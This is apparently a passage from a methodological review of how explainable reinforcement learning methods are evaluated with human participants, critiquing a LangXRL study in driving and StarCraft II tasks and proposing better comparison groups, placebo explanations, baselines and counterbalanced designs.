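| Statement, in short | Who answered | LangXRL | Rationalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| It helps me find the agents' limitations | Developers | 6.0 (5.0–6.5) | 5.0 (3.5–6.0) |
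| I know when the agent works and how to collaborate with it | End users | 6.0 (5.0–6.0) | 5.0 (3.5–6.0) |
| It gives enough detail about the agents' reasoning | All | 5.0 (4.25–6.0) | 3.0 (2.0–4.0) |
| The explanations are consistent with the agents' behaviour | All | 5.5 (5.0–6.75) | 4.0 (3.0–5.0) |
| The explanations are reasonable in most situations | All | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| The explanations are easy to understand | All | 4.5 (3.25–5.75) | 5.0 (3.25–5.75) |
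| I like the interface and interactions | All | 5.0 (4.25–6.0) | 3.5 (3.0–5.0) |

The end users' ratings are the only result that Wu and colleagues report for end users alone. The statement they rated has two parts, and a person could know when an agent fails without knowing how to work with it. The median rating of 6 also reflects the end users' beliefs about themselves. Wu and colleagues had data on each end user's success at the controls, but they do not report comparing it with the ratings.

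Participants found LangXRL slightly harder to understand than the rationalization method, although they performed better after using it. Wu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to its extra components, such as the highlighted history. With only 14 participants, the half-point difference in understanding means little.

Participants were more critical of the rationalization method's accuracy. Eleven of the 14 noticed behaviour that did not match its explanations. One explanation attributed a car's braking at an intersection to a pedestrian walking along the road. A participant who had seen the car brake slightly at every traffic light did not think the pedestrian had anything to do with it.

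### What the paper leaves unclear

The most important omission is the order in which participants used the two methods. Wu and colleagues say that each participant used both, but not which came first or whether the order varied. Participants needed practice with the keyboard, the traffic and the battles, so if everyone tried the rationalization method first, some of LangXRL's advantage could have come from that practice.

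It is also unclear how many episodes each person played. Wu and colleagues describe 10 episodes for each task but report separate success rates for the two methods. Participants may have played 10 episodes after each method, for a total of 20 per task and 40 overall. Or they may have played only 10 per task, either split between the methods or all after one method. If all 10 followed one method, each person's score would apply only to that method.

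Forty episodes would have been hard to fit into the session, which lasted about an hour and included a 10-minute interview. If participants had spent the other 50 minutes only on episodes, they would have had about 75 seconds for each, or 150 seconds if there were 20. But that time also had to cover the tutorial, installation, explanations and ratings. A battle between six marines can end quickly, but a drive across a busy city takes longer. Wu and colleagues do not report how long participants spent with each method's explanations, so participants may have given one method's explanations more attention.

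The difference in the exposure phase makes the combined scores harder to interpret. Developers, unlike end users, had looked for mistakes in agents that made extra ones. This may have taught them to watch other cars closely, or it may have misled them about how the agents normally drive. Separate scores for the two groups would have shown whether the difference affected the results.

The agents also differed between participants. Wu and colleagues assigned four people an agent trained with deep Q-learning, a method in which the agent learns to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. All four found the rationalization method's explanations unsatisfactory. One of them, who knew nothing about RL, noticed an explanation that attributed the car's acceleration to a green light when the light was red. When reporting this, Wu and colleagues do not say how they trained the other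 ten participants' agents, why these four got a different kind, or how the four scored in the acting test. Four of 14 participants are enough to lower the rationalization method's average score if its explanations misled them badly.

The study had 14 participants, but one of the people quoted is participant 15. The numbering may have a gap.

### Merits and publication

Despite these gaps, Wu and colleagues measured people's behaviour as well as their opinions, as Gyevnar and Towers urged researchers to do two years later. Gyevnar and Towers focused on two uses of explanations, debugging and human-agent teaming. Wu and colleagues had already tested debugging with developers and planted faults, and teaming with mixed squads of people and agents in StarCraft II.

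Wu and colleagues sensibly chose two tasks that have little in common, driving in traffic and commanding a marine. They used two because a participant might already be familiar with one of them. One participant said she had not known StarCraft II before the study. Success rates were higher after LangXRL in both tasks, so the result is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of the simulator or the map.

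The end users also had real experience using RL models that others had built, whereas many studies rely on online workers who have never used such a system. But Wu and colleagues do not say that any of the seven had used a driving or StarCraft II agent before, so their experience may have been with something different, such as a recommender system. Wu and colleagues list as limitations that they covered only two tasks, that both were simulations, and that participants' first impressions of the interface may have influenced the results.

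The study does not seem to have been peer reviewed. On 29 October 2025, the first author Xiaoran Wu's page on dblp, an online computer science bibliography, listed it only as a preprint. Such listings can lag behind, and on that date the page also listed only a preprint of the later paper by Yang and colleagues, which has since become a conference paper. But a delay of almost three years would be unusual. The study does not seem to have been replicated either. The StarCraft II experiment by Yang and colleagues isn't a replication, because it tested a different method without human players.

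## What a better score says about understanding

Wu and colleagues conclude from the success rates that LangXRL helped people learn how the agents behave and trust them appropriately. They argue that explanations teach participants about the agents' faults and limits, or correct how far participants trust the agents, and that participants who have learned this do better when they take over a car or a marine. They therefore take a higher score to show that participants have learned it.

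Developers found more of the planted faults with LangXRL, which lends some support to the claim that participants learned about the agents. For end users, the only direct evidence of this is their own ratings.

Such knowledge also plausibly helps people act. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes a person's mental model of an AI as a function m: x → {T, F}, which marks whether she trusts the AI to handle each input x correctly. An accurate model improves her decisions when the AI gives advice, because she knows which advice to accept. But nobody received advice in Wu and colleagues' test, and the agent whose faults a participant had studied was no longer driving her car. She could use her knowledge only to deal with the other 149 cars or the other two marines, so it didn't help on a drive where no other car came near her.

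Inferring better understanding from a higher score is the weakest step, because explanations can raise scores in other ways. Suppose an explanation that improves understanding has a 90% chance of raising the score, and one that doesn't has a 60% chance. If improved understanding was as likely as not beforehand, a higher score raises its probability to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 60%. If a better design cut the 60% chance to 10%, the same result would raise the probability to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 90%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how well the researchers have ruled out other causes of the higher score.

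An unchanged score is also ambiguous, because a participant may know what the car beside her is about to do and still press the wrong key.

### Four routes from an explanation to a score

An explanation can teach the task itself. A participant who repeatedly reads that cars brake for pedestrians may start looking for pedestrians earlier, and would then have fewer collisions even in a town with no RL agents. In StarCraft II, a participant who did not know the game said it helped her to see that one unit was safe because another was drawing the enemy's fire. She could use this tactic by stepping in front of a wounded marine, no matter who controlled it.

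*State2Explanation* (2023) tried to measure this kind of learning. Participants played either Connect 4 or Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, before and after watching an expert agent play. Some saw explanations of the agent's moves, while others only watched. In Lunar Lander, the craft's starting position and push varied from game to game, so participants could not simply repeat a landing that had worked. The agent was not their teammate, so knowing its habits helped them only if those habits were good ways to play.

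Anticipating the other agents is the route to a better score that is closest to Wu and colleagues' argument. A driver who has learned that very slow agents brake only for a red light should let a car pass if it is creeping towards her at a junction. In StarCraft II, an experienced participant noticed that the agents rarely took account of anything that had happened more than three time steps earlier. She might expect her teammates to stop reacting to an enemy that had moved out of sight, and keep watch for it herself.

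A participant can also learn when not to rely on the agents, which takes less knowledge because she only needs to know where they fail. Drivers often assume the road is clear if the car in front keeps its speed, but someone who knows that the agents ignore bicycles coming from the right will check for herself. In StarCraft II, a participant who has seen her teammates leave nearly dead enemies alive may finish off such an enemy herself before moving on to the next target.

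But distrusting everyone can have the same effect as distrusting only those who warrant it. A driver who distrusts every car and drives very slowly through the town will avoid many collisions. Such distrust does more harm in StarCraft II, because a participant who never trusts her teammates to finish off an enemy wastes shots.

Finally, explanations can make people more motivated or more confident. A participant who enjoyed using LangXRL's interface may still be concentrating on her tenth drive. In StarCraft II, a nervous participant may keep her marine out of range, leaving two marines to fight three, while a confident one moves forward and shoots. In Wu and colleagues' study, one participant said LangXRL had made them "more confident to interact", and such confidence can help even if the belief behind it is wrong.

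### Telling the routes apart

Researchers could separate these routes with follow-up measurements. They could move participants to a new map, or replace the agents with others that succeed as often but behave differently. They could also pause the action and ask participants to predict what an agent will do next, or bring them back a week later. The table shows the results expected if LangXRL's advantage came from each route alone.

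| What the explanation improved | New map, same agents | Same map, different agents | Questions about what the agents will do | Retest a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill at the task | Advantage remains, unless participants learned particular streets | Remains | No advantage | Mostly remains |
| Anticipation of the agents | Remains where they behave the same way | Disappears | Clear advantage | Mostly remains |
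| Knowledge of when not to rely on them | Remains where they have the same faults | Disappears, and needless caution may cost points | Advantage in scenes where they fail | Mostly remains |
| Motivation or confidence | Remains | Remains | Little advantage | Disappears |

Changing the agents is the most useful of these measurements for testing Wu and colleagues' claim. If participants kept their whole advantage among unfamiliar agents, they had probably learned little about the original ones. A retest could then help show whether the advantage came from skill or enthusiasm, but a lost advantage would be inconclusive, because people also forget skills.

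Testing people on a new map mainly shows whether they memorised details of the old one. In StarCraft II, a new map may also require new agents, because an agent trained on the 3m map, which has three enemies, has no action for attacking a fourth. Researchers can combine the two kinds of test by asking people to predict what agents will do on a new map. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, participants saw a map on which a team had failed a task, with an explanation of the conditions the team had not met. They then predicted the agents' behaviour on another map.

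### Other measures

Gyevnar and Towers list measures of how people use explanations when debugging or working with agents. The table applies these measures to driving and StarCraft II.

| Measure | Example | What it captures | Explanations that give the answer away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | Will this car brake, turn or keep going? | Whether a person can follow a single decision | Any that name the action, such as "so I brake" |
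| Goal | Is this car trying to arrive quickly or to stay in the right-hand lane? | Whether she knows the agent's overall aim | Any that describe the reward |
| Sub-goal | Is this marine retreating or drawing fire? | Whether she can follow a plan lasting several steps | Any that state the immediate purpose, such as "to avoid the pedestrian" |
| State change | What would have to be different for the car to keep going? | Whether she knows what the decision depends on | Any that show an altered scene and the new action |
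| Task completion | How many battles does the team win? | The result of everyone's actions together | None, but direct advice can raise the score without understanding |
| Conflict between teammates | How often do two marines block each other? | Coordination | None, but instructions about who does what can reduce conflict |
| Time taken | How many seconds does she need to answer or finish? | Mental effort or efficiency, with a lot of noise | Any that give away the answer she is being timed on |

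Each prediction measure has practical drawbacks. Researchers can easily check a prediction of the next action by running the policy, but an agent may take thousands of actions while pursuing a goal, and a person who can predict one of them may not know the goal. To test whether people can identify goals, researchers have to write several reward functions and train an agent on each. Sub-goals have no agreed definition, so researchers may have to label them by hand. For questions about state changes, researchers need a lot of computation to find the smallest change that would alter the action.

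Conflict is hard to measure, but it could be more informative than the win rate in a test like Wu and colleagues'. In Gyevnar and Towers' example of a game with a villager and a soldier, the soldier may stay so close to the villager that the villager cannot farm. In the driving test, researchers could count how often a participant and an agent's car tried to enter the same gap. Fewer clashes would suggest that the participant was anticipating the other cars, whereas a safe arrival might depend more on her steering.

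An explanation reveals the answer only if it is about the scene in the question. A LangXRL sentence about one crossing does not reveal what the agent does at another, so researchers could use LangXRL in an exposure phase and ask about new scenes afterwards. They would have to turn off its editing function during the questions, because participants could otherwise change the scene and see how the agent responds.

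### When the measures disagree

The choice of measure would matter less if people who predicted well also acted well and gave high ratings. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a prediction test with a decision task. Both used 24 pictures of meals and a simulated AI that classified each meal by whether fat made up at least a given share of its nutrients. One type of explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and the other showed four meals it had classed as similar.

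In the prediction test, 183 people predicted the AI's decisions. They were right 64% of the time with either type of explanation, and 62% said they would rather use the AI that showed similar meals. In the decision task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with each type of explanation in turn. This time, 63% preferred the ingredient lists. But when the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 63% of the time with similar meals and 48% with ingredient lists.

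The prediction test therefore missed a difference that affected decisions, and the people making decisions preferred the explanation that protected them less from the AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues think attention is the reason. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI well, but a person judging a meal can glance at the recommendation and agree. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used this effect by having 30 people predict a StarCraft II agent's next action only to get them reasoning about its behaviour.

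Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and obtained the same main results. But their AI gave advice on separate pictures, so the study can't show how large the gap would be in a task where each action affects the next. Over all the meals, the two types of explanation led to similar accuracy, and the difference appeared only when the AI was wrong. A driving study could likewise report separately on the moments when a nearby agent makes a mistake, because that is when people need to know not to rely on it.

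People can also understand an agent better without making better decisions about it. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) trained three agents to play Ms. Pac-Man. They rewarded one for the game's normal points, one for eating power pills and one for staying alive. Participants were split into three groups and saw five situations for each agent. Two groups could also move a slider that gradually changed each picture into one meant to make the agent act differently. For instance, if a ghost disappeared and the agent then took the shortest path, the ghost had probably been keeping it away.

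Participants first tried to pick the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, for a maximum of three points. Those who saw pictures made with the new method averaged 1.65, and those who saw no altered pictures averaged 0.8. All participants then chose which agent to send into the game to score points or to survive, and the groups did not differ significantly. Huber and colleagues suggest that participants also needed to know more about Ms. Pac-Man. An aggressive agent can eat blue ghosts and outscore an agent that lives longer, but people often assume that the agent that lives longest will score most. Similarly, a driver may know that the car beside her swerves for pedestrians but not know how much room to leave.

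The new method did not make participants more satisfied either. Huber and colleagues tested whether they were more satisfied than the group without altered pictures. The p-value was 0.996, which means they were less satisfied.

The gain in understanding should be interpreted with some caution. Huber and colleagues excluded people who never looked at the altered pictures, a rule that could not apply to the group without them. The analysis therefore included all 30 people in that group but only 23 of 30 in the group with the new method, who may have been the more attentive ones. The altered pictures also produced the intended action only 46% to 59% of the time, so participants learned something useful from explanations that were often wrong.

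People's preferences also did not match their performance in a study of simulated motorway driving. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) found that people judged an agent's priorities best when they saw both a chart of expected rewards and a video of what would have happened after another action. Yet 26 of the 49 people who tried all three options ranked this combination last. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026), 38 people played a cooking game with an agent. Explanations had no significant effect on performance, but spoken ones weakened the bond people felt with the agent.

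### Identifying an agent's goal

Towers later tested one of the measures from the catalogue. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, he and his colleagues trained Ms. Pac-Man agents, each to pursue one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. They showed 100 online participants a situation with an explanation and asked which goal the agent was pursuing, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. Participants answered four questions for each of four explanation methods and said how confident they were in each answer.

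| What participants saw | Correct answers | Correct answers when "very confident" | Average rating of understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent playing on from a similar situation in training | 53.0% | 60.3% | 3.56 |
| Text and a chart of the rewards it expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 35.5% | 3.01 |
| Sentence stating its next action | 28.7% | 20.8% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24.4% | 3.23 |

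Participants gave the sentence and the video almost the same rating for understanding, although they did little better than chance with the sentence. Confident answers were generally more likely to be right with the video, but the 48 "very confident" answers given with the sentence were right less often than chance.

The averages also hide some shortcuts. With the reward chart, participants recognised the agent that was trying to lose a life 50.5% of the time and the others at roughly chance. Only that agent received negative rewards, so participants could identify its goal from a minus sign. With the sentence, they recognised the surviving agent 46.5% of the time, but they chose "survive" in 144 of 400 answers, and guessing it at that rate would have been right 36% of the time. The video showed what an agent did next, so people could recognise its goal without learning why it had made the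 decision they were asked about.

Towers and colleagues acknowledge that they asked only four questions per method, that they did not check whether participants were paying attention, and that some participants found the instructions confusing. The agents also sometimes played badly, which makes their goals harder to recognise. These weaknesses probably lowered accuracy, but they don't explain why people rated a nearly useless explanation as highly as the best one.

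### The case for prediction tests

Despite the results with pictures of meals, prediction tests have advantages over acting tests. They are quicker and cheaper to run. Half of Towers and colleagues' participants finished within about 14 minutes, and each received £5, while Wu and colleagues needed about an hour with each person. Buçinca and colleagues concede that realistic tasks take enough time and money to slow research down. Prediction tests also let researchers ask everyone about the same scenes, whereas in an acting test the situations participants meet depend on how they drive.

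Prediction also tests understanding more directly than driving does. If a person correctly predicts that a car will ignore a bicycle from the right, and she couldn't easily have guessed it, she has shown that she knows something about the car. Her answer doesn't depend on how fast she can find the brake key. A wrong answer shows what she believes instead. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals, so the maps were leading people to particular mistakes. A crash in the driving test has too many possible causes to reveal a mistaken belief so clearly.

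But a person who can answer questions about an agent may not use that knowledge in traffic, so the best evidence would come from having the same people answer questions and drive. The questions should come after the drives, because asking them first might make participants pay more attention to the agents. Buçinca and colleagues may have seen this kind of effect when they asked 11 people to think aloud during the decision task. Eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the prediction test.

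With prediction and driving results for each participant, researchers could check whether the people who predicted the agents best also improved most at driving. If they did, Wu and colleagues' argument would be much stronger. If driving improved but predictions did not, the explanations more likely taught people to drive, or made them try harder, than taught them about the agents.

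## What the explanation should be compared with

Participants in Wu and colleagues' study won battles at a rate 13.7 percentage points higher after using LangXRL than after using rationalization. But they used LangXRL through its interactive interface and read the rationalization method's explanations as plain text. They may have won more because LangXRL's explanations were better, because its interface was better, or because they spent longer with a tool that gave them more to do.

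### Separating content from interface

A 2 × 2 design, which pairs each kind of explanation with each kind of interface, can separate the first two causes. Wu and colleagues tested two of the four combinations, and the table's win rates for the other two are invented.

| | Plain text | Interactive replay |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalization | 51.5% | 54.7% (invented) |
| LangXRL | 62.0% (invented) | 65.2% |

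In this example, LangXRL's explanations add 10.5 points with either interface, and the interactive replay adds 3.2 points with either kind of explanation, so the content of the explanations accounts for most of the 13.7-point difference. If the two invented figures were swapped, the interface would account for most of it. If both were 51.5%, LangXRL's explanations would help only people who could explore them in the replay.

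LangXRL's content and interface are hard to separate completely. Any method's sentences can appear beside a replay with a slider. But the highlights come from LangXRL's influence graph, and the editing function runs the policy on an altered scene, so both give the user information about the agent. One solution is to provide the replay and slider with both LangXRL and the method it is compared with, and to count highlights and editing as part of LangXRL's content.

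*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) compared rules, visual explanations and ordinary language as ways of explaining Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings in few trials. All three raised trust scores, although rules raised five of the six components of trust and language raised only one. Trust scores are ratings, so they can't show whether format affects what people do.

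A 2 × 2 design doesn't control for time, and people may spend longer with the interactive version. If everyone gets ten minutes, the test measures which explanation helps more in ten minutes. If people can stop when they like, the result also depends on how long each version holds their interest, which matters outside the laboratory. In that case researchers should record how long each person spends.

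### No explanation, or only a description

Comparing two explanations with each other doesn't show whether either is better than no explanation. The rationalization method's explanations may have misled people, since most participants noticed behaviour that didn't match them. If people who only watched replays would have won 51.5% of battles, LangXRL raised the win rate by 13.7 percentage points. If they would have won 65.2%, LangXRL made no difference and the rationalization method lowered the win rate by 13.7 points.

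Explanations can have negative effects. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) studied agents that choose actions using explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. People who received full explanations trusted the system less than people who received none, possibly because the explanations were too long or complex. The study could find this only because it included a group that received no explanations.

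Gyevnar and Towers recommend that every study include a no-explanation condition to check whether people perform close to chance or are biased in certain cases. A test of how people act needs this condition even more than a multiple-choice test does. Guessing among four goals gives 25% accuracy, but no one can calculate in advance how many battles a person will win without an explanation.

The comparison group should watch the agents for as long as everyone else, because people can learn an agent's habits from a replay alone. If this group took the controls without watching a replay, researchers could mistake what the other participants learned from the replay for an effect of the explanation.

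Gyevnar and Towers also suggest that the comparison group could sometimes read a description of the agent's next action without a reason, such as "I attack enemy 2". This separates the value of the reason from the value of knowing what the agent is doing. In a crowded battle, a beginner may not see which enemy a marine is shooting at. If "I attack enemy 2" helps her as much as "I observed enemy 2 losing health, so I attack enemy 2", the reason added nothing to the help she got from knowing the target.

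### Placebo explanations

A placebo explanation looks like an explanation but gives no information about how the system works. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, took the idea from an experiment by Langer and colleagues at a library photocopier. When someone asked to go first to copy a few pages and gave no reason, 60% of people agreed. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", 93% agreed, compared with 94% when the person claimed to be in a rush.

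Eiband and colleagues asked 30 people to plan meals with a diet app for a mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. They randomly assigned ten people to each of three versions, which gave no explanations, placebo explanations or real explanations. A typical placebo was "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The real explanations described how the app used the details to work out calories and nutritional needs.

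Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of the ten given placebo explanations and all ten given real ones. When the app recommended salad for lunch, four people in the placebo group and four in the real explanation group chose it, but nobody without an explanation did.

Eiband and colleagues conclude that studies should include a placebo, because the mere presence of an explanation could produce the effect. But the groups were small, and all the participants had an IT background. The placebo text also included a claim that the recommended meal would give the best result, which could itself be a reason to choose the salad, apart from any effect of the word "because".

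Later studies show that bad explanations can make people trust or follow an AI less, so they aren't neutral placebos. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed an AI's advice when it gave bogus explanations, which sounded plausible but didn't reflect its reasoning, than when it gave none. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), people mistrusted a moderately accurate classifier most when its explanations were nonsensical.

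A StarCraft II placebo should therefore be true but uninformative, for example "I attack enemy 2 because my policy selected this action." It should also be about as long as the genuine sentence, so that both take similar time to read. Shuffling LangXRL's sentences so that each appears beside the wrong battle would be a mistake, because participants might learn something false or stop reading, and the genuine explanations would then look better than they are.

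### A fair rival and a missing part

Someone choosing between two explanation methods should compare them in the same interface. The result depends on how good the rival method is. A researcher repeating Wu and colleagues' test now should also include a recent language-model method, such as the one by Yang and colleagues, because a win over rationalization alone would be weak evidence about which available method is best.

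Researchers can find out which part of an explanation matters by removing one part and keeping the rest. For LangXRL, they could drop the purpose from each sentence, so that "I observed a pedestrian moving right, so I brake to avoid the pedestrian" ends at "brake". If drivers do just as well, the purpose wasn't helping them, which would be useful to know because the purpose has less support than the rest of the sentence. But an unchanged score doesn't always mean that a part is useless. If the sentence and the highlights give drivers the same information, removing either one alone could leave the score unchanged and make both look unnecessary.

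### The agents alone and the person alone

Showing whether the person and the agents should work together at all takes two reference scores, one for the agents alone and one for the person alone, which comparisons between explanations don't provide. Wu and colleagues report neither score for StarCraft II. The published win rates of other agents on the same map, 3m, show how much the missing scores matter.

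Samvelyan and colleagues trained agents with three RL algorithms (QMIX, IQL and COMA), repeating the training 12 times for each. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (2020) gives results for two more algorithms, IPPO and MAPPO. *AVA* (2025) instead tested vision-language models, which process both images and text.

| What controlled the three marines | Median win rate on 3m | Worst training run |
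|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 100% | 95% |
| IQL | 100% | 87% |
| COMA | 91% | 83% |
| IPPO | 100% | not given |
| MAPPO | 99.875% | not given |
| Open-source Qwen3-VL models | 40% and 50%, each over 20 battles | does not apply |

A team that wins 65.2% of its battles does badly compared with the trained agents in this table. But if its own agents would have won only 40% or 50% without a person, the person has improved the team by 15 to 25 percentage points. Wu and colleagues based their simulator on PyMARL, the training software that Samvelyan and colleagues released with the map, so Wu and colleagues' agents were probably closer to the top of the table, though their algorithm, training or game settings may have differed. They could have measured how often the agents win without a person by letting an agent control the third marine for a few hundred battles.

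Another baseline that needs no participants is the win rate of two agents teamed with a marine that stands still. If that team wins 60% of battles, a person who raises the win rate to 65.2% has contributed very little, but if it wins 20%, the person is important to the team even though a third agent might do better. Agents that trained together may also rely on each other's usual behavior, so a competent new teammate can disrupt their coordination.

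The person-alone score is harder to define. One person could command all three marines, but that takes more keyboard work than commanding one, so a low score might reflect slow key presses. Slowing the game down would help. In the driving test, the person already controls the whole car, so the nearest equivalent is her success rate without an explanation. The agent-alone score would come from an agent driving the same car between the same points. The agents' success rates in the fault-finding test can't serve as a reference, because Wu and colleagues had tampered with the agents' decisions.

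### What the wider evidence suggests

Many experiments on humans and AI have collected both reference scores, for humans alone and for AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. On average, humans with AI did better than humans alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of humans alone and AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

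The result depended heavily on which of the two was stronger. When humans were better alone, combining them with AI produced a gain over both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a human produced a loss compared with the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same set-up for different tasks:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
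| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who are better at a task than the AI may also be better at judging when to trust it. If so, a person would likely lower the win rate on 3m, where trained agents can win almost every battle.

Explanations made no significant difference to the results, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers focus less on them. That conclusion would be premature for StarCraft II, because in over 95% of the systems they analysed, a human received input from an AI and then made the final decision, whereas a participant controlling one of three marines receives no advice and can't overrule her teammates. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the human and the AI in advance. Their average effect (g = 0.22) had a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so it could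 be a loss or a large gain.

The same researchers have since automated the work in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to find and read experiments on generative AI, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Humans with AI again did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of humans alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the results, about 9%, included a score for the AI alone, so Wu and colleagues' omission is common.

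This time, people gained more from AI when it gave explanations (p = 0.002) and when the human and the AI divided the work. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both findings as exploratory because they tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, and because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. They checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. The new analysis also covered only generative AI, so an RL agent driving a car would not qualify. Neither analysis can replace directly comparing people who received explanations with people who didn't.

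### Practice and order

When each participant uses both methods, as in Wu and colleagues' study, a skilled player raises the scores of both equally, but practice favours whichever method comes second. The rationalization method comes first in the paper's descriptions of the procedure, but participants may or may not have followed that order.

Suppose LangXRL's true advantage over rationalization is 5.7 points, and practice adds 8 points to whichever method comes second. If everyone starts with rationalization, LangXRL appears to lead by 13.7 points. *Counterbalancing* means half the participants use the methods in one order and half in the other. LangXRL then leads by 13.7 points in one half and trails by 2.3 in the other, which averages to the correct advantage of 5.7.

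A before-and-after study has the same weakness. In the Bayesian optimisation study, participants rated themselves more familiar with the system in the phase with explanations than in the earlier baseline phase, but familiarity may increase with time even without explanations.

Counterbalancing works only if the first method affects the second equally in both orders. That's unlikely when an explanation teaches something. A participant who learns about focus fire from LangXRL won't forget it when she switches to rationalization. Suppose people win 50% of battles with rationalization, LangXRL adds a lasting 10 points, and practice adds 8:

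| Order | First score | Second score | LangXRL's apparent advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalization, then LangXRL | 50% | 68% | 18 points |
| LangXRL, then rationalization | 60% | 68% | −8 points |

The average advantage is 5 points, half the true figure. Comparing only the first scores gives the correct 10. A between-participant design also compares only first scores, because each person uses one method. It is safer whenever people can carry what they have learned from one condition to the next, but it needs more people.

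It also makes it harder for participants to guess which method the researchers prefer. In Wu and colleagues' study, only LangXRL came with a tutorial and installation help, so participants could easily have worked out which method the researchers had built.

Within-participant designs still work well for testing which of two explanations people prefer. They can also suit live explanations that people retain little from once the display is off, such as a warning that the car ahead is braking.

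### The best decision available

Even with a good comparison group, a researcher may not know whether a gain of five points is large. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) recommends comparing people with the best performance that the available information allows. This is the performance of a perfectly rational participant who knows the possible situations, how likely each one is, how the information relates to them and how the researchers award points. She chooses the action a with the highest expected score, Σ q(θ) S(a, θ), where q(θ) is the probability she gives to situation θ after seeing the information and S(a, θ) is the score for taking action a in that situation.

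Suppose a driver waits at a junction as another car approaches. Going gains her 1 point if the car brakes and loses her 4 if it doesn't, and waiting scores 0. Half the cars brake. If she can't tell which, going is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1.5 points on average, so she should always wait. If an explanation has taught her which cars brake, she can go in front of those and wait for the others, for an average of 0.5. The explanation can add at most 0.5 points per junction to the score from always waiting, and a group that improves on that score by 0.1 has achieved a fifth of the possible gain.

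If 95% of the cars brake, a driver who knows nothing else should always go, which earns an average of 0.75 points. Perfect knowledge raises this to 0.95. The explanation can now add only 0.2 points, so even an excellent one might appear to fail. Hullman and colleagues advise researchers to simulate an experiment in this way before running it, to check whether the information could improve scores enough to matter.

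The benchmark also lets researchers judge a decision separately from its outcome. A driver who waits for a car that would have braked has still decided well if she had no way of knowing it would brake. The benchmark can also help locate mistakes. A participant may start with the wrong idea of how often agents ignore bicycles, misread the explanation, change her mind too little after reading it, or know what to do but press the wrong key. Hullman and colleagues call these prior, receiver, updating and optimization losses. Extra questions, such as how likely the next car is to brake, can help tell them apart.

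These comparisons work only if participants know what counts as success. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of decisions made with AI help, 39 of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information to work out the best decision. Wu and colleagues don't report what they told participants about scoring. Participants who thought that speed counted would have taken risks that more cautious drivers avoided, and the explanations would not have caused that difference.

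Nobody can calculate the best decision at every moment of a StarCraft II battle, but the win rate of three trained agents at least shows what a team can achieve. For a single scene, researchers could have agents play out each of the marine's possible actions many times and see which leads to the most wins.

### A complete StarCraft II test

A better version of the StarCraft II test would start without participants. The researchers would run 1,000 battles with three agents and 1,000 with two agents and a motionless marine, which would keep the standard error of each win rate to at most 1.6 percentage points. If the two rates are close, the third marine hardly matters and the researchers need a harder map. They would then simulate one player who attacks the nearest enemy and another who also uses everything the explanations reveal about the player's teammates. If the second player wins no more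 often than the first, the explanations contain nothing useful for this task.

Participants would practise with the keys and play ten battles, so that the analysis could allow for differences in skill. The researchers would then randomly assign each person to one of seven groups. Everyone would spend ten minutes with the same recorded battles.

| Group | Sentences | How participants see the battles |
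|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Replay with a slider |
| 2 | Placebo | Replay with a slider |
| 3 | Rationalization | Ordinary video, with the sentences in a list |
| 4 | Rationalization | Replay with a slider |
| 5 | LangXRL | Ordinary video, with the sentences in a list |
| 6 | LangXRL | Replay with a slider |
| 7 | LangXRL | Replay with a slider, highlighted history and editing |

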